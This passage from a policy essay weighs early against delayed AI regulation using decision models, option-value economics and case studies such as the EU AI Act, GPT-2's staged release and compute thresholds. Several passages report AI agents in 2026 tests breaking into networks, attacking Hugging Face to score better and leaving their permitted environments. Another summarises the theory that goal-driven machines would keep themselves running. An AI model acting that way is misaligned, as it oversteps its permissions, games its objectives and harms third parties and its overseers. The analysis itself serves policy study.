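3. Early action costs E whatever happens. If the hazard is real and the measure is well aimed, no loss follows. If the measure misses but the government can still correct it, the government pays K as well. The expected cost is E + p(1 − q)K = 20 + 36 = 56.

Correctable early action has a slightly lower expected loss than waiting, even though the measure is more likely to fail than to work. Early action is the better choice whenever E is less than pqK, which is 24 here.

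Early action wins only narrowly. Its advantage disappears if q falls below a third, p falls below about 8%, or late action would avert more than 60% of the loss. Discounting can also remove it, because most of the cost of waiting comes later. If the second period is ten years away and the government discounts future costs at 2% a year, waiting becomes slightly cheaper. Two people who agree about the danger could therefore disagree about early action because one of them expects late action to work better.

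The most a government should pay for early action rises in proportion to p. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert's probability of extinction from AI was about eight times the median superforecaster's. If they agreed on everything else in the model, the expert should be willing to pay about eight times as much for the same measure.

### Adding correction, evidence and missed warnings

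The result changes with what happens after a mistake and how well late action works.

| Case | Waiting | Early action |
|---|---|---|
| First figures | 60 | 56 |
| Early action rules out later correction | 60 | 80 |
| Late action averts 90% of the loss | 20 | 32 |
| An evidence-seeking measure costing 3 raises s to 0.7 | 43 | 47 |
| Waiting reveals the hazard in time only half the time | 80 | 68 |
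| The same, but early action stops learning altogether | 80 | 80 |

An early measure might itself become entrenched, leaving the government unable to correct a mistake. If the measure then failed, the government would suffer the whole loss. The expected cost is E + p(1 − q)L = 20 + 60 = 80, and q would have to be above 0.6 for the measure to beat waiting. With the first figures, then, the government should act early if it can correct a mistake, and otherwise wait.

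If late action averts 90% of the loss, K falls to 200 and waiting costs 20. The early measure alone costs 20, so even if it were certain to be well aimed, it could do no better than waiting. Here the power problem is too weak to support the Collingridge reply.

An evidence-seeking measure, such as a duty to report incidents, could raise s by giving the government an earlier warning. If it raises s from 0.5 to 0.7, K falls to 400, and waiting costs 40 plus 3 for the measure. The total of 43 is lower than the cost of either original choice. Adding the early restriction raises it to 47, so the government does better with the measure alone. This result depends on how much the measure improves late action, and an unenforced reporting duty might not improve it at all.

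The first figures assume that the government always learns about the hazard in time. Let r be the chance that it does. If it doesn't, it suffers the full loss L. A real hazard that early action has not prevented then costs rK + (1 − r)L, which is 800 when r is 0.5. Waiting costs 80 and early action costs 20 + 48 = 68, so missed warnings strengthen the case for acting early.

But a restriction can also keep people from learning. If a government limited AI so tightly that nobody could observe the hazard, a misdirected measure would leave the full loss of 1,000, and the expected loss from early action would be 80, the same as from waiting. The effect is larger when a government would have learned more by waiting. If a government that waits is certain to learn in time (r = 1), early action loses its advantage if it reduces that chance below about 83%.

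### Choosing without a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to any value for p, and Collingridge distrusted decisions that depend on probabilities. Someone who shares their doubts can compare regrets instead. The regret of a choice is how much worse its outcome is than the outcome of the best choice in the same situation.

| | Hazard not real | Hazard real, early measure hits | Hazard real, early measure misses |
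|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting | 0 | 600 | 600 |
| Correctable early action | 20 | 20 | 620 |

A government that acts early can regret at most the 20 it spent, while one that waits may regret 580, the difference between 600 and 20. A government that wants to keep its worst regret as small as possible should therefore act early.

This method avoids disputes about p by ignoring p, which makes it too permissive. With these figures, a government that followed it would pay up to 300 for early action, even if the hazard had only a one-in-a-million chance of being real. It would also choose a measure it could never correct over waiting, because the worst regret from such a measure is 420, which is lower than the worst regret from waiting. The method therefore helps only when the danger is credible.

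### What it means to keep options open

Economists have studied similar choices since the 1970s, mostly in environmental policy. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher asked whether a society should develop a piece of wild land now or wait until it knows more about the consequences. They assumed that the development is irreversible and that the information arrives with time whether or not anyone builds. Fisher later set out the model step by step in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (1997).

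Suppose building a dam now brings a net benefit of 10 in the first period. In the second period, it brings either a gain of 100 or a loss of 60, with equal probability.

1. A planner who considers only averages expects a second-period gain of 20. Building now is worth 10 + 20 = 30 and building later only 20, so the planner builds now.
2. A planner who expects to learn which outcome is coming can wait and build only in the good case. Waiting is then worth half of 100, or 50, so the planner waits.

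The difference between 50 and 20 is the option value, the gain from being able to use what one learns. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Claude Henry (1974) reached a similar result using the example of a ring road that would destroy public forests around Paris. He showed that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with their averages make irreversible choices too often, even if they aren't averse to risk.

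In Arrow and Fisher's model, waiting means not building, whereas in the debate over AI it usually means leaving AI unregulated while companies go on building it. Option value can therefore favour early restrictions on AI when the irreversible step is the spread of AI itself, as when a developer publishes the weights of a dangerous model. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) describes a precautionary principle of this kind, in which a society pays a premium to stay flexible while it gathers information.

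Waiting can mean giving up too much. If the dam brought 40 in the first period, building at once would be worth 60, while waiting would still be worth only 50. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, quote Arrow and Fisher's own warning that an irreversible action may still be worth taking. Irreversibility is a drawback to weigh against the benefits.

Option value also requires a chance to learn, as the OECD notes. Fisher adds that information is valuable only if the decision-maker can still act on it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that reliable probabilities of AI catastrophe will not arrive, nobody should accept the burden of keeping options open to get them. A government could still accept that burden to learn about narrower matters, such as whether a model can break into company networks.

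### When expected learning favours caution

Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, showed that expecting to know more later is a reason to be more cautious now only under certain conditions. He considered someone who makes a choice, receives a message about the future, makes another choice and then finds out what the future holds. He examined how the first choice changes when the message will be more informative.

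If a first choice can completely lock in the second, a person who expects better information has less reason to lock it in. Similarly, the more a planner expects to learn, the less farmland it makes sense to pave for highways at first.

Saving for the future works differently. Spending is irreversible because money already spent can't be invested later, so someone who expects to learn more about investment returns has a reason to save more. But better information also makes savings more useful, so the person can afford to spend more today. Which effect is larger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how strongly someone dislikes risks to their wealth. In Epstein's example, the person saves more if their risk aversion is below 1 and less if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the prospect of better information makes no difference.

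Epstein's general condition concerns how the benefit of keeping a little more flexibility varies with what the person believes after receiving the message. Better information spreads these later beliefs further apart. If the benefit is a convex function of beliefs (a curve that bends upwards), the spread raises the average benefit, so the person should keep more flexibility. If it is concave, the person should keep less. If it is neither, the answer depends on the particular information.

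Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, replied that expected learning favours flexibility in more cases than economists had recognised. They agreed that it may not when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another.

Both effects matter for AI. A government that expects to learn more has a reason to avoid steps it can't reverse, but it may also tolerate more risk now because it expects to respond well later. The two-period model includes only the second effect. Raising r from 0.5 to 1 reduces the loss from waiting by 20 and the loss from early action by only 12, because the government that waited relies more on the warning. Confidence in future research can therefore weaken the case for early restrictions.

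### The lasting cost of a mistaken rule

Environmental damage is often hard to reverse, and so is spending to prevent it. Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, calls both irreversibilities and shows that lasting damage gives a government a reason to act early, while sunk policy costs, such as power companies' spending on cleaner equipment, give it a reason to wait.

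Pindyck's example is a pollutant emitted at a rate of 300,000 tons a year. Stopping the emissions costs $2 billion, none of which the government can recover. Each ton in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2% of the pollutant disappears annually. After ten years the damage per ton will turn out to be either $10 or $30, with equal probability. He discounts future amounts at 4% a year.

A standard cost-benefit analysis favors acting now, with benefits of $2.5 billion. But the government could also wait ten years and act only if the damage proves to be $30. Waiting saves $1.330 billion in expected policy costs and adds $1.243 billion in expected pollution damage, so it is better by $87 million.

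This result reverses easily. If only 1% of the pollutant disappears each year, the damage lasts longer and acting early is worth $162 million more than waiting. If the pollutant disappears at the original rate but the government can recover 90% of the policy's cost by repealing it, acting early is worth $98 million more. But if the government could recover less than 62.5%, it would never repeal the policy, because keeping it would be worth more than the money recovered.

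Greater uncertainty makes waiting more attractive in the version without repeal. If the later damage per ton is either nothing or $40, the average is still $20, but waiting is better by $506 million. A government that waits still acts in the bad case, so it gains the money it avoids wasting in the good case. Pindyck also modeled a government that can act at any time against a pollutant that never disappears. Under his main assumptions, the government should delay until the benefits are more than twice the cost.

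These results are a serious challenge for supporters of early action because they show that uncertainty and irreversible harm do not by themselves justify it. But the results depend on pollution building up gradually. In Pindyck's example, a government that waits ten years can still stop all later emissions. The bad case would matter much more if waiting could allow a single catastrophe. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, notes that sunk policy costs often have a larger effect than irreversible environmental damage, and he has re-examined this finding for damage that begins at a tipping point. An AI catastrophe would probably be closer to a tipping point than to the gradual buildup of pollution.

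Recoverable costs also make early action less expensive in the two-period model. Suppose a government can recover half of E once it learns that an early measure was unnecessary or misdirected. With the first figures, this would happen 96% of the time, and the expected cost of early action would fall from 56 to 46.4. A government could recover more of the cost of a reporting duty than of a long ban on new models.

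### How slowly to adopt a transformative technology

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to AI. In its model, every sector of an economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to have disastrous uses, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. A risk-neutral planner decides when each sector should adopt the new technology.

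The planner learns about the danger as time passes, however few or many sectors have adopted the technology. If μ is the chance that a disaster is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike, each year without one makes the planner more confident:

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% probability, μ, that the new technology will eventually cause a disaster. If it will, the expected wait is 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%. A sector should switch to the new technology once the extra output exceeds the expected loss from being unable to switch back.

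They assume that half of the sectors using the technology would get stuck, and that yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year, and the planner discounts the future at 4%. If the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, adoption should take about 40 years, starting slowly and speeding up once the planner is fairly sure that no disaster is coming.

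If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, adoption should take almost 60 years, partly because the possible damage grows along with the technology's abilities. Permanent damage that starts at $1 a year has a present value of about $71 if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 if it grows by 3.8%. The benefits also grow, but most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them. If the damage would be small compared with a sector's output, faster improvement instead favours faster adoption.

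Firms left to themselves would adopt the technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, a government could let firms use it freely in safer sectors and keep it out of the most dangerous ones until the risk has fallen.

The exact lengths of time deserve little weight. The 3.8% growth rate is so close to the 4% discount rate that small changes in either would change them greatly, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain the inputs are. Their learning rule also fits AI imperfectly. It treats every quiet year as reassuring, but a quiet decade with weak AI systems is little evidence about the next decade's systems. A gradual start is no longer possible for ordinary chatbots, but the advice is still usable for sectors that have barely begun to rely on AI, especially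 if a failure there would affect many people.

### Whether people have to use AI to learn about it

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, questions the assumption that learning comes with time. In his model it comes from use, so the more people use AI, the more likely they are to discover any harm it does. In each of two periods, AI brings a benefit b per unit of use, and if it proves harmful it also does damage d, which is larger than b.

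Suppose b is 1, d is 4, and next period's results count 90% as much as this period's. A planner who could learn nothing would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. Now suppose the chance of harm is 30%, but full adoption reveals any harm and the planner can then abandon AI without penalty.

1. Full adoption in the first period has an expected loss of 0.2, because the benefit is 1 and the expected damage is 1.2.
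2. If no harm appears, which happens 70% of the time, the planner keeps AI and gains 1 in the second period. This is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 today.
3. The total is a gain of 0.43, so the planner should adopt AI fully in order to learn about it.

With these figures, full adoption is worthwhile as long as the chance of harm is below about 39%. The general limit is (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), where δ is the weight on the second period. The January 2024 draft gives the denominator as d − δb, which does not follow from the payoffs in Gans's proof. Correcting it lowers the limit but does not change his main point.

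If nobody can reverse adoption, learning from use favors partial adoption over full adoption or none. A planner who puts the chance of harm at 20% would adopt AI fully if no learning were possible. With learning, the planner should adopt it at about 69% in the first period, because full adoption would leave the planner stuck with any harm it revealed. A planner who puts the chance at 26% would avoid AI without learning, but should adopt it at about 47% with learning.

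Whether Gans's result or Acemoglu and Lensman's holds therefore depends on where learning comes from. A society can hold back and still learn if knowledge comes with time or from research, but not if it comes only from use. Acemoglu and Lensman mention this last possibility in their conclusion, adding that early use might also increase the risk. The strength of each result also depends on how easily adoption can be reversed. When it is easy to reverse, learning from use favours going faster, and learning from research gives no separate reason to slow down.

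Fisher and Hanemann had drawn the same distinction almost forty years earlier. An oil company may have to drill to find out whether an offshore site contains oil, but biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann thought environmental questions were more often of the second kind. They also pointed out that when learning requires development, a small amount may be enough.

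AI raises questions of both kinds. Testing a model's hacking ability before launch is closer to studying the plants, but such tests cannot show how a society will adjust to the model. Gans makes a similar point, and adds that laboratory tests can exaggerate harm as well as miss it. For example, a short trial might show that AI discourages students, while years of use would show that it also gives them better teaching.

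This is a problem for the strict form of the Collingridge reply. Its knowledge premise, that people learn what they need only through wide use, is Gans's assumption, and it gives a planner a reason to adopt AI faster unless adoption is hard to reverse. A defender who also cites Acemoglu and Lensman in support of delay combines two incompatible accounts of learning. It would be more consistent to argue that AI is hard to reverse and that small trials or private tests can reveal much of the danger, but that argument requires a weaker knowledge premise than Collingridge's original claim.

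Gans also accepts part of the power problem, since developers may have settled on one type of AI by the time harms appear. He proposes funding several types from the start, which a government could do without slowing adoption.

### When late action stops being worthwhile

Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, argue that the case for a strong measure on AI may weaken as evidence accumulates, whereas people usually expect such a case to improve. They describe AI and its surroundings as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small failure can spread from one part to the next. A fault in one widely used model, for instance, could appear in thousands of products at once.

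Their analogy is a pandemic. Closing borders works best before a disease has spread, when officials still know little about it. Months later they know much more, but closing borders may achieve almost nothing, which makes it harder to justify.

The two-period model gives the same result if s falls over time. Late action costs 100 and averts a share s of a loss of 1,000, so it is worth taking only while s is above 0.1. Once s falls below that, a government that has finally proved the danger would do better to accept the loss than to act, so it would gain nothing from having met the demand for mature theory.

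The analogy makes early action on AI look somewhat better than it is. Health officials at the start of a pandemic already know that people infect one another and that keeping them apart slows this down. With AI, the government may not know what harm is spreading or how to stop it. Kolt and colleagues emphasise that nobody can reliably forecast what AI systems will be able to do, and they want rules that regulators can revise as they learn. The same unpredictability lowers q, the chance that an early measure is well aimed.

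The argument also implies that some early measures should end. Once a dangerous model's weights are public, for example, a restriction on publishing them protects almost nobody.

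## Testing the objection that early action on weak theory is misdirected

In the two-period model, the early measure had a 40% chance of being well aimed. Many critics of early AI regulation would say that is too high. They argue that lawmakers who don't understand a danger will probably regulate the wrong thing. The mistaken rule may protect established companies from competition and may stop the experiments that would have exposed the mistake.

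If these critics are right, the case for early action is much weaker. Lowering the chance of good aim from 40% to 10% raises the expected loss from correctable early action from 56 to 74, compared with 60 for waiting. If the measure is also too entrenched to correct, the expected loss is 110. Defenders of the Collingridge reply can't dismiss this objection, because the information problem is itself a reason to expect poor aim.

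### Learning by trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for this objection in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted trial and error with "trial without error", a policy under which nobody may try anything until they have shown that it is safe. People discover most dangers, and most remedies, by trying things, so a society that forbids risky trials gives up safety it would have learned to produce, along with wealth that would have helped it cope with disasters. Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, the ability to recover from harm, to prevention. He thought prevention suitable mainly where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it.

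The economist John Cochrane makes a similar argument about AI. In July 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced that sixteen Nobel laureates had joined other economists and AI researchers in a statement on AI's economic effects, titled "We Must Act Now". Cochrane responds to it in *AI Must We Act Now*, a Cato Institute podcast interview. He points out that early aeroplanes were dangerous, but no regulator told Orville Wright how to set the flaps, and people fixed the problems of air travel as they met them. He wants anyone who proposes a regulation to first identify a market failure and then show that the regulation would correct it.

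Most of Cochrane's argument is about jobs, where waiting is reasonable because a government can watch unemployment rise and respond. The argument is less convincing for catastrophes, because trial and error works only when people survive the errors and notice them. Wildavsky himself recommended courting small dangers to avoid large ones. Civil aviation also owes its safety partly to the built-in precaution that Parson describes. As for the market failure, the break-ins during AI tests in 2026 harmed companies that had no part in the tests.

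Those break-ins were errors small enough for the developers to learn from, and they did. Publishing the weights of a dangerous model, however, is a trial that nobody can end. Wildavsky's reasoning also applies to regulation, since legislators learn to regulate AI partly by trying. A small rule they can repeal is also a trial, so his argument is much stronger against sweeping rules than against modest ones.

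### Speculative dangers and scarce attention

In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann criticised how ethicists discussed nanotechnology. They would begin with a mere possibility, such as a radical enhancement of the human body, and then treat it as a fact whose consequences society had to prepare for at once. Nordmann considered ethical concern a scarce resource, so worrying about imaginary devices left less of it for technologies that already existed.

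Sinha (2026) argues in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* (2026), a chartered engineer who writes as "prof serious" worries that governments will take false comfort from having acted and neglect existing, undramatic problems. The engineer also describes a circle in which uncertainty justifies restrictions that then preserve it.

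A useful test based on Nordmann's criticism is to ask what supports the "if". Experiments now support the claim that AI can break into company networks, but support for the claim that AI could permanently escape human control is much weaker. Sinha names two triggers for the wave of concern in September 2026. One was the resignation of an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Nordmann might well have objected to that warning, but the other trigger was a real event, the attack on Hugging Face.

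Attending to future dangers doesn't always mean neglecting present ones. A hospital that secures its network against AI intruders also protects it from human ones.

Prof serious wants governments to set up an observatory instead of writing rules based on conjecture. The observatory would have access to data on how people use AI, receive reports of incidents and near misses, and have a direct route to bodies that could quickly restrict a use. A government would have to grant most of these powers before anyone had proved serious harm, so the proposal is a form of early action. The engineer expressly wants evidence from tests and near misses to prompt intervention before people get hurt.

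### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor give the most developed version of the objection in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They expect AI to have large effects, but over decades, because organisations change slowly. They also expect people to stay in control of it.

They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk. In this scenario, an advanced AI system acts against its developers' or users' intentions, with disastrous results. By "speculative" they mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help settle the matter. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty.

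Their argument that precaution could backfire has four steps.

1. People who fear an uncontrollable superintelligence favour nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open weights.
2. Nonproliferation leaves powerful models in the hands of a few companies. Many products then rely on the same model, so one flaw can expose them all, and fewer researchers have the access they need to study safety.
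3. If the main danger is people using AI for their own ends, society needs many defenders with good tools.
4. A precaution against superintelligence would therefore make the more ordinary dangers worse.

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to build resilience, mostly at the point where an attack would do harm. For example, filters and browser protections work better against fraudulent email than restrictions on writing emails do. Narayanan and Kapoor would also screen purchases of dangerous materials to guard against biological weapons.

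The accidents of 2026 test one of their assumptions. They argued that an organisation would trust an AI system with important decisions only after it had behaved well in less important ones, and that people would soon shut down and redesign a robot that stole paperclips. Anthropic and OpenAI did change their practices after the accidents, much as this argument suggests. But careful deployment could not have protected Hugging Face, because the attack happened during testing.

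Narayanan and Kapoor's position on open models is also weak. They admit that promoting these models could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they recommend doing it cautiously and staying ready to change course. Nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that a good policy should do no harm if its assumptions turn out to be wrong, and publishing the weights of the most capable models is hard to reconcile with that rule.

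Kapoor and Narayanan do not oppose early action in general. They support transparency requirements for developers, incident reporting, early-warning systems and whistleblower protection, which they expect to help however AI develops. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up from May 2026, they accept that precaution is sometimes warranted but ask for a stronger justification when a measure restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm or bypasses normal lawmaking. They think nonproliferation can gain a few months at most. Those months could still be valuable if defenders used them to repair their systems, and Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar point about testing models before release.

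They have since become more open to the possibility of rapid change. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan argued that the framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will try to measure progress towards such self-improvement, partly to provide early warning. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly and favour a broad set of defences, centred on resilience and including alignment.

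### Rules that outlast their reasons

Critics also fear that a mistaken rule will stay in place. Cochrane points out that AI companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on models and data centres, while a model loses its value within months, so they have a strong reason to welcome rules that keep rivals out. If companies needed a regulator's approval before release, he expects officials would use it to censor what chatbots say. Prof serious adds that repealing a rule may be easier than undoing its technical effects, because engineers will have designed systems around it.

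Encryption is a good example in support of the objection. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, the American government believed that strong encryption would put criminals beyond the reach of the law. It imposed export controls, proposed a built-in way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. The fear had some basis, since criminals do use encryption, but the government badly underestimated the benefits, which came to include online banking and shopping. Court rulings and executive decisions eventually removed the restrictions.

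Cochrane's own example, nuclear power, is less clear. He says vague fears shut it down for a generation. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner's chapter in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), gives figures that suggest finances also played a part. By late 1975, more than three years before the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned or unfinished reactors and cancelled nine. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than forecast. Fear may still have done serious damage if it led utilities to burn more coal, because coal pollution killed so many people.

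Whether a rule protects incumbents depends on its design. Licensing lets officials decide who may compete, whereas a reporting duty that covers only the largest developers applies to the incumbents.

### The European Union's AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared. The Commission assumed that the danger of an AI system depends on its intended purpose, so it proposed banning a few uses, placing heavy duties on a list of high-risk ones, such as hiring and policing, and placing few duties on the rest. Language models fitted this scheme badly because people can use them for almost anything. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, added a chapter on general-purpose models. The final law appeared in July 2024.

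So lawmakers corrected the biggest mistake while the law was still a draft. A faster legislature would have passed the Act without that chapter.

Lind (2026) argues in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* that regulators go wrong by treating AI as one technology. He would treat it as many tools with different uses and rely mainly on existing law. The 2021 proposal also started from uses, which is why it overlooked general-purpose models. SB 1047 started from the models, and Newsom vetoed it partly for ignoring how people used them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a list of uses can be too crude. Calling all of insurance high-risk may be a category error, because an insurer might use AI to decide a claim or merely to read a scanned form.

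In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted amendments that delayed much of the Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for most systems on the high-risk list moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and others to August 2028. The list's eight categories and the main duties did not change. *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, an article by Mills from 29 November 2026, gives the same December date and adds that the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models still began on 2 August 2026. The rules on general-purpose models, which lawmakers added late, are therefore in force before the core of the original design.

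Besides moving dates, the amendments lighten duties for smaller organisations and add restrictions on AI-generated intimate images of people who have not consented, according to Philip Haynes's *EU AI Act implementation* (2026), written for the ALFIE research project. But Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the Act regulates too much and that the amendments mostly gained time.

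The delay suggests that legislators find it easier to postpone a detailed rule than to redesign it. It doesn't prove that the categories were wrong, since worries about European competitiveness also drove the delay, and the technical standards companies needed were late. Companies that had prepared for the original deadline presumably could not recover what they had spent.

### The staged release of GPT-2

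In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several plausible paragraphs, but withheld the largest version, fearing that people would use it to produce misleading news, impersonate others and automate spam. It released larger versions in stages over the following months. By the time it released the full model on 5 November, OpenAI had found no strong evidence of misuse, and two researchers from Brown University had already published a replication.

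OpenAI overestimated how dangerous GPT-2 was but correctly identified the kind of danger. By 2026, Bengio and colleagues considered the evidence of harm from AI-generated media robust. The precaution also had little downside, since it delayed public access to one model by about nine months. Because it was one company's decision, ending it didn't require repealing a law.

The more lasting damage was to the credibility of later warnings. Almost six years later, Casado was still citing GPT-2 as a reason to discount fears about stronger models. Anyone who acts early on weak evidence runs this risk, even when the measure is easy to reverse.

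### Thresholds for training computation

Policymakers needed a way to pick out the most dangerous models before anyone had tested them. They chose the amount of computation used in training, because models trained with more computation had usually been more capable. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk.

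From late 2024, developers began to get large improvements by having models compute for longer while answering a question. A threshold for training doesn't count that computation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 shows how much a threshold could miss. A common estimate of training computation is

C ≈ 6ND

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) active for each piece of text, and D is the number of pieces of text in training. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces of text, so C is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. That is a third of the European threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model built on V3 that reasons at length before answering and performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests.

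The threshold also applies to one model at a time, whereas the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents working together. Even an accurate count of training operations does not measure coordination among agents.

These thresholds fail more by missing some models than by targeting the wrong ones. The models that broke into AISI's simulated networks came from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose largest training runs are presumably well above both thresholds. A threshold is useful for deciding which models to examine first, but it is a poor measure of whether a model is safe.

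The two rules also proved less permanent than critics feared. President Trump revoked the American order in January 2025, fifteen months after it was issued. In Europe, the Commission can change the threshold without a new Act, and can designate a model below it as posing a systemic risk.

### Early theories of AI alignment

Much early writing on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want, imagined a machine with one fixed goal. Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) are well-known examples. In the simplest version, the machine has a utility function U, which gives every possible outcome a score, and it chooses the action a with the highest expected score:

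EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the machine takes action a. For almost any U, a capable machine would have reason to keep itself running and gather resources, because both help it score well. In Bostrom's example, a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips uses up everything people need to live.

Few governments acted on this theory, but it shaped years of research, especially on idealised agents at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California. Developers then built the leading systems by training neural networks on human writing. Nobody wrote a utility function for these systems, and they usually understand what an ordinary request means. In 2024 the institute put policy and public communication ahead of research because it no longer expected the research to succeed in time.

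The theory was wrong about what advanced AI would look like, but some of the dangers it described have occurred. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the hope of scoring better, which is the sort of behaviour the theory led people to expect. But they did not behave like perfect maximisers, since some put their own tasks at risk to help others.

A detailed law based on 2014 theory might have required developers to submit each system's utility function for inspection, but today's developers would have none to submit. A law requiring developers to report any system that left its permitted environment would have applied to the events of 2026 without amendment.

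### A review of alleged false alarms

Hansen and Tickner tried to find out how often early warnings lead to unnecessary regulation. They searched the literature and interviewed experts to collect 88 alleged false alarms about health or the environment. They counted a case as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and scientists later had at least high confidence (67% or more) that the suspected risk did not exist. They judged this from international scientific reviews where they could, then national ones, then journal articles.

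| Finding | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain tumours |
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| No regulation followed | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had defined the risk too narrowly | 7 | Nuclear power |
| The remedy would create another risk | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Critics had even listed the destruction of the ozone layer as a false alarm. The four real false alarms were saccharin, food irradiation, a 1976 vaccination campaign against swine flu, and a decision to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned. Only the saccharin and irradiation cases involved limits on a product or technology.

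Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced, but their sample can't support this. Most of the cases came from a few critics' books, including one by Wildavsky, so the review tests those critics' claims rather than how often regulation in general is mistaken. The share of false alarms also depends on the 32 undecided cases. Suppose regulators had acted in all of them. If every risk proved real, false alarms would make up 6% of the 64 cases that are real, undecided or false. If no risk proved real, the share would be 56%. The review's definition of a false alarm also leaves out rules that address a real danger at far too high a cost.

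They suggest that regulators can catch unnecessary rules quickly, but their own cases are mixed. The government stopped the swine flu campaign within a year. But Congress required warning labels on saccharin in 1977, after studies found bladder cancer in rats. It removed the requirement only in 2000, after scientists had concluded that the mechanism did not apply to people.

The swine flu case also shows how a government can prepare for a danger without committing to a forecast. In January 1976 a new flu strain infected twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one died. The strain resembled the one behind the 1918 pandemic, and several theories at the time suggested that a major epidemic was due. President Ford decided to vaccinate everyone in the country. Officials stopped after about 40 million people had received the vaccine, because of reports of a rare nerve disease among them,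 and the epidemic never came.

One member of the advisory committee had proposed making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Some of the others thought distribution would then take too long, which was a reasonable worry, since most of the vaccine had arrived too late in 1957. But storing the vaccine would have left open the decision to vaccinate, and nobody would have suffered side effects for an epidemic that didn't happen.

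### What early work is good for

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, drew a similar distinction in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He asked whether an hour of work does more good now or closer to the danger. Detailed solutions are usually better left until later, because people working long in advance can't yet see what form the danger will take. Other work is more valuable early. A small change of direction has more time to take effect, and the benefits of acquiring skills or recruiting others accumulate.

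Suppose a researcher spends 100 hours on a technical solution that has a 20% chance of fitting the eventual problem. The expected result is 20 useful hours. If she instead spends them training a colleague who later works 1,000 hours, with a 60% chance that the work fits, the expected result is 600 useful hours. These invented figures show why building capacity can be worthwhile even when nobody has a reliable theory yet.

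Capacity can also be misdirected, because people trained in one theory may keep looking for the dangers it describes. This is close to Collingridge's worry about dogmatic experts. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that AI safety research concentrates on what models can do, while little is known about how attackers use them. A government that followed Ord's advice would do well to fund researchers who disagree with one another.

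### Objections to acting at all

Most of the mistakes in these cases were in the details. The European categories, the computation thresholds and the utility function all depended on a guess about what AI would be like. Fears about incumbents and blocked experiments apply mainly to rules that restrict people or are hard to repeal. Neither kind of objection is a reason not to collect incident reports or hire people who can test models.

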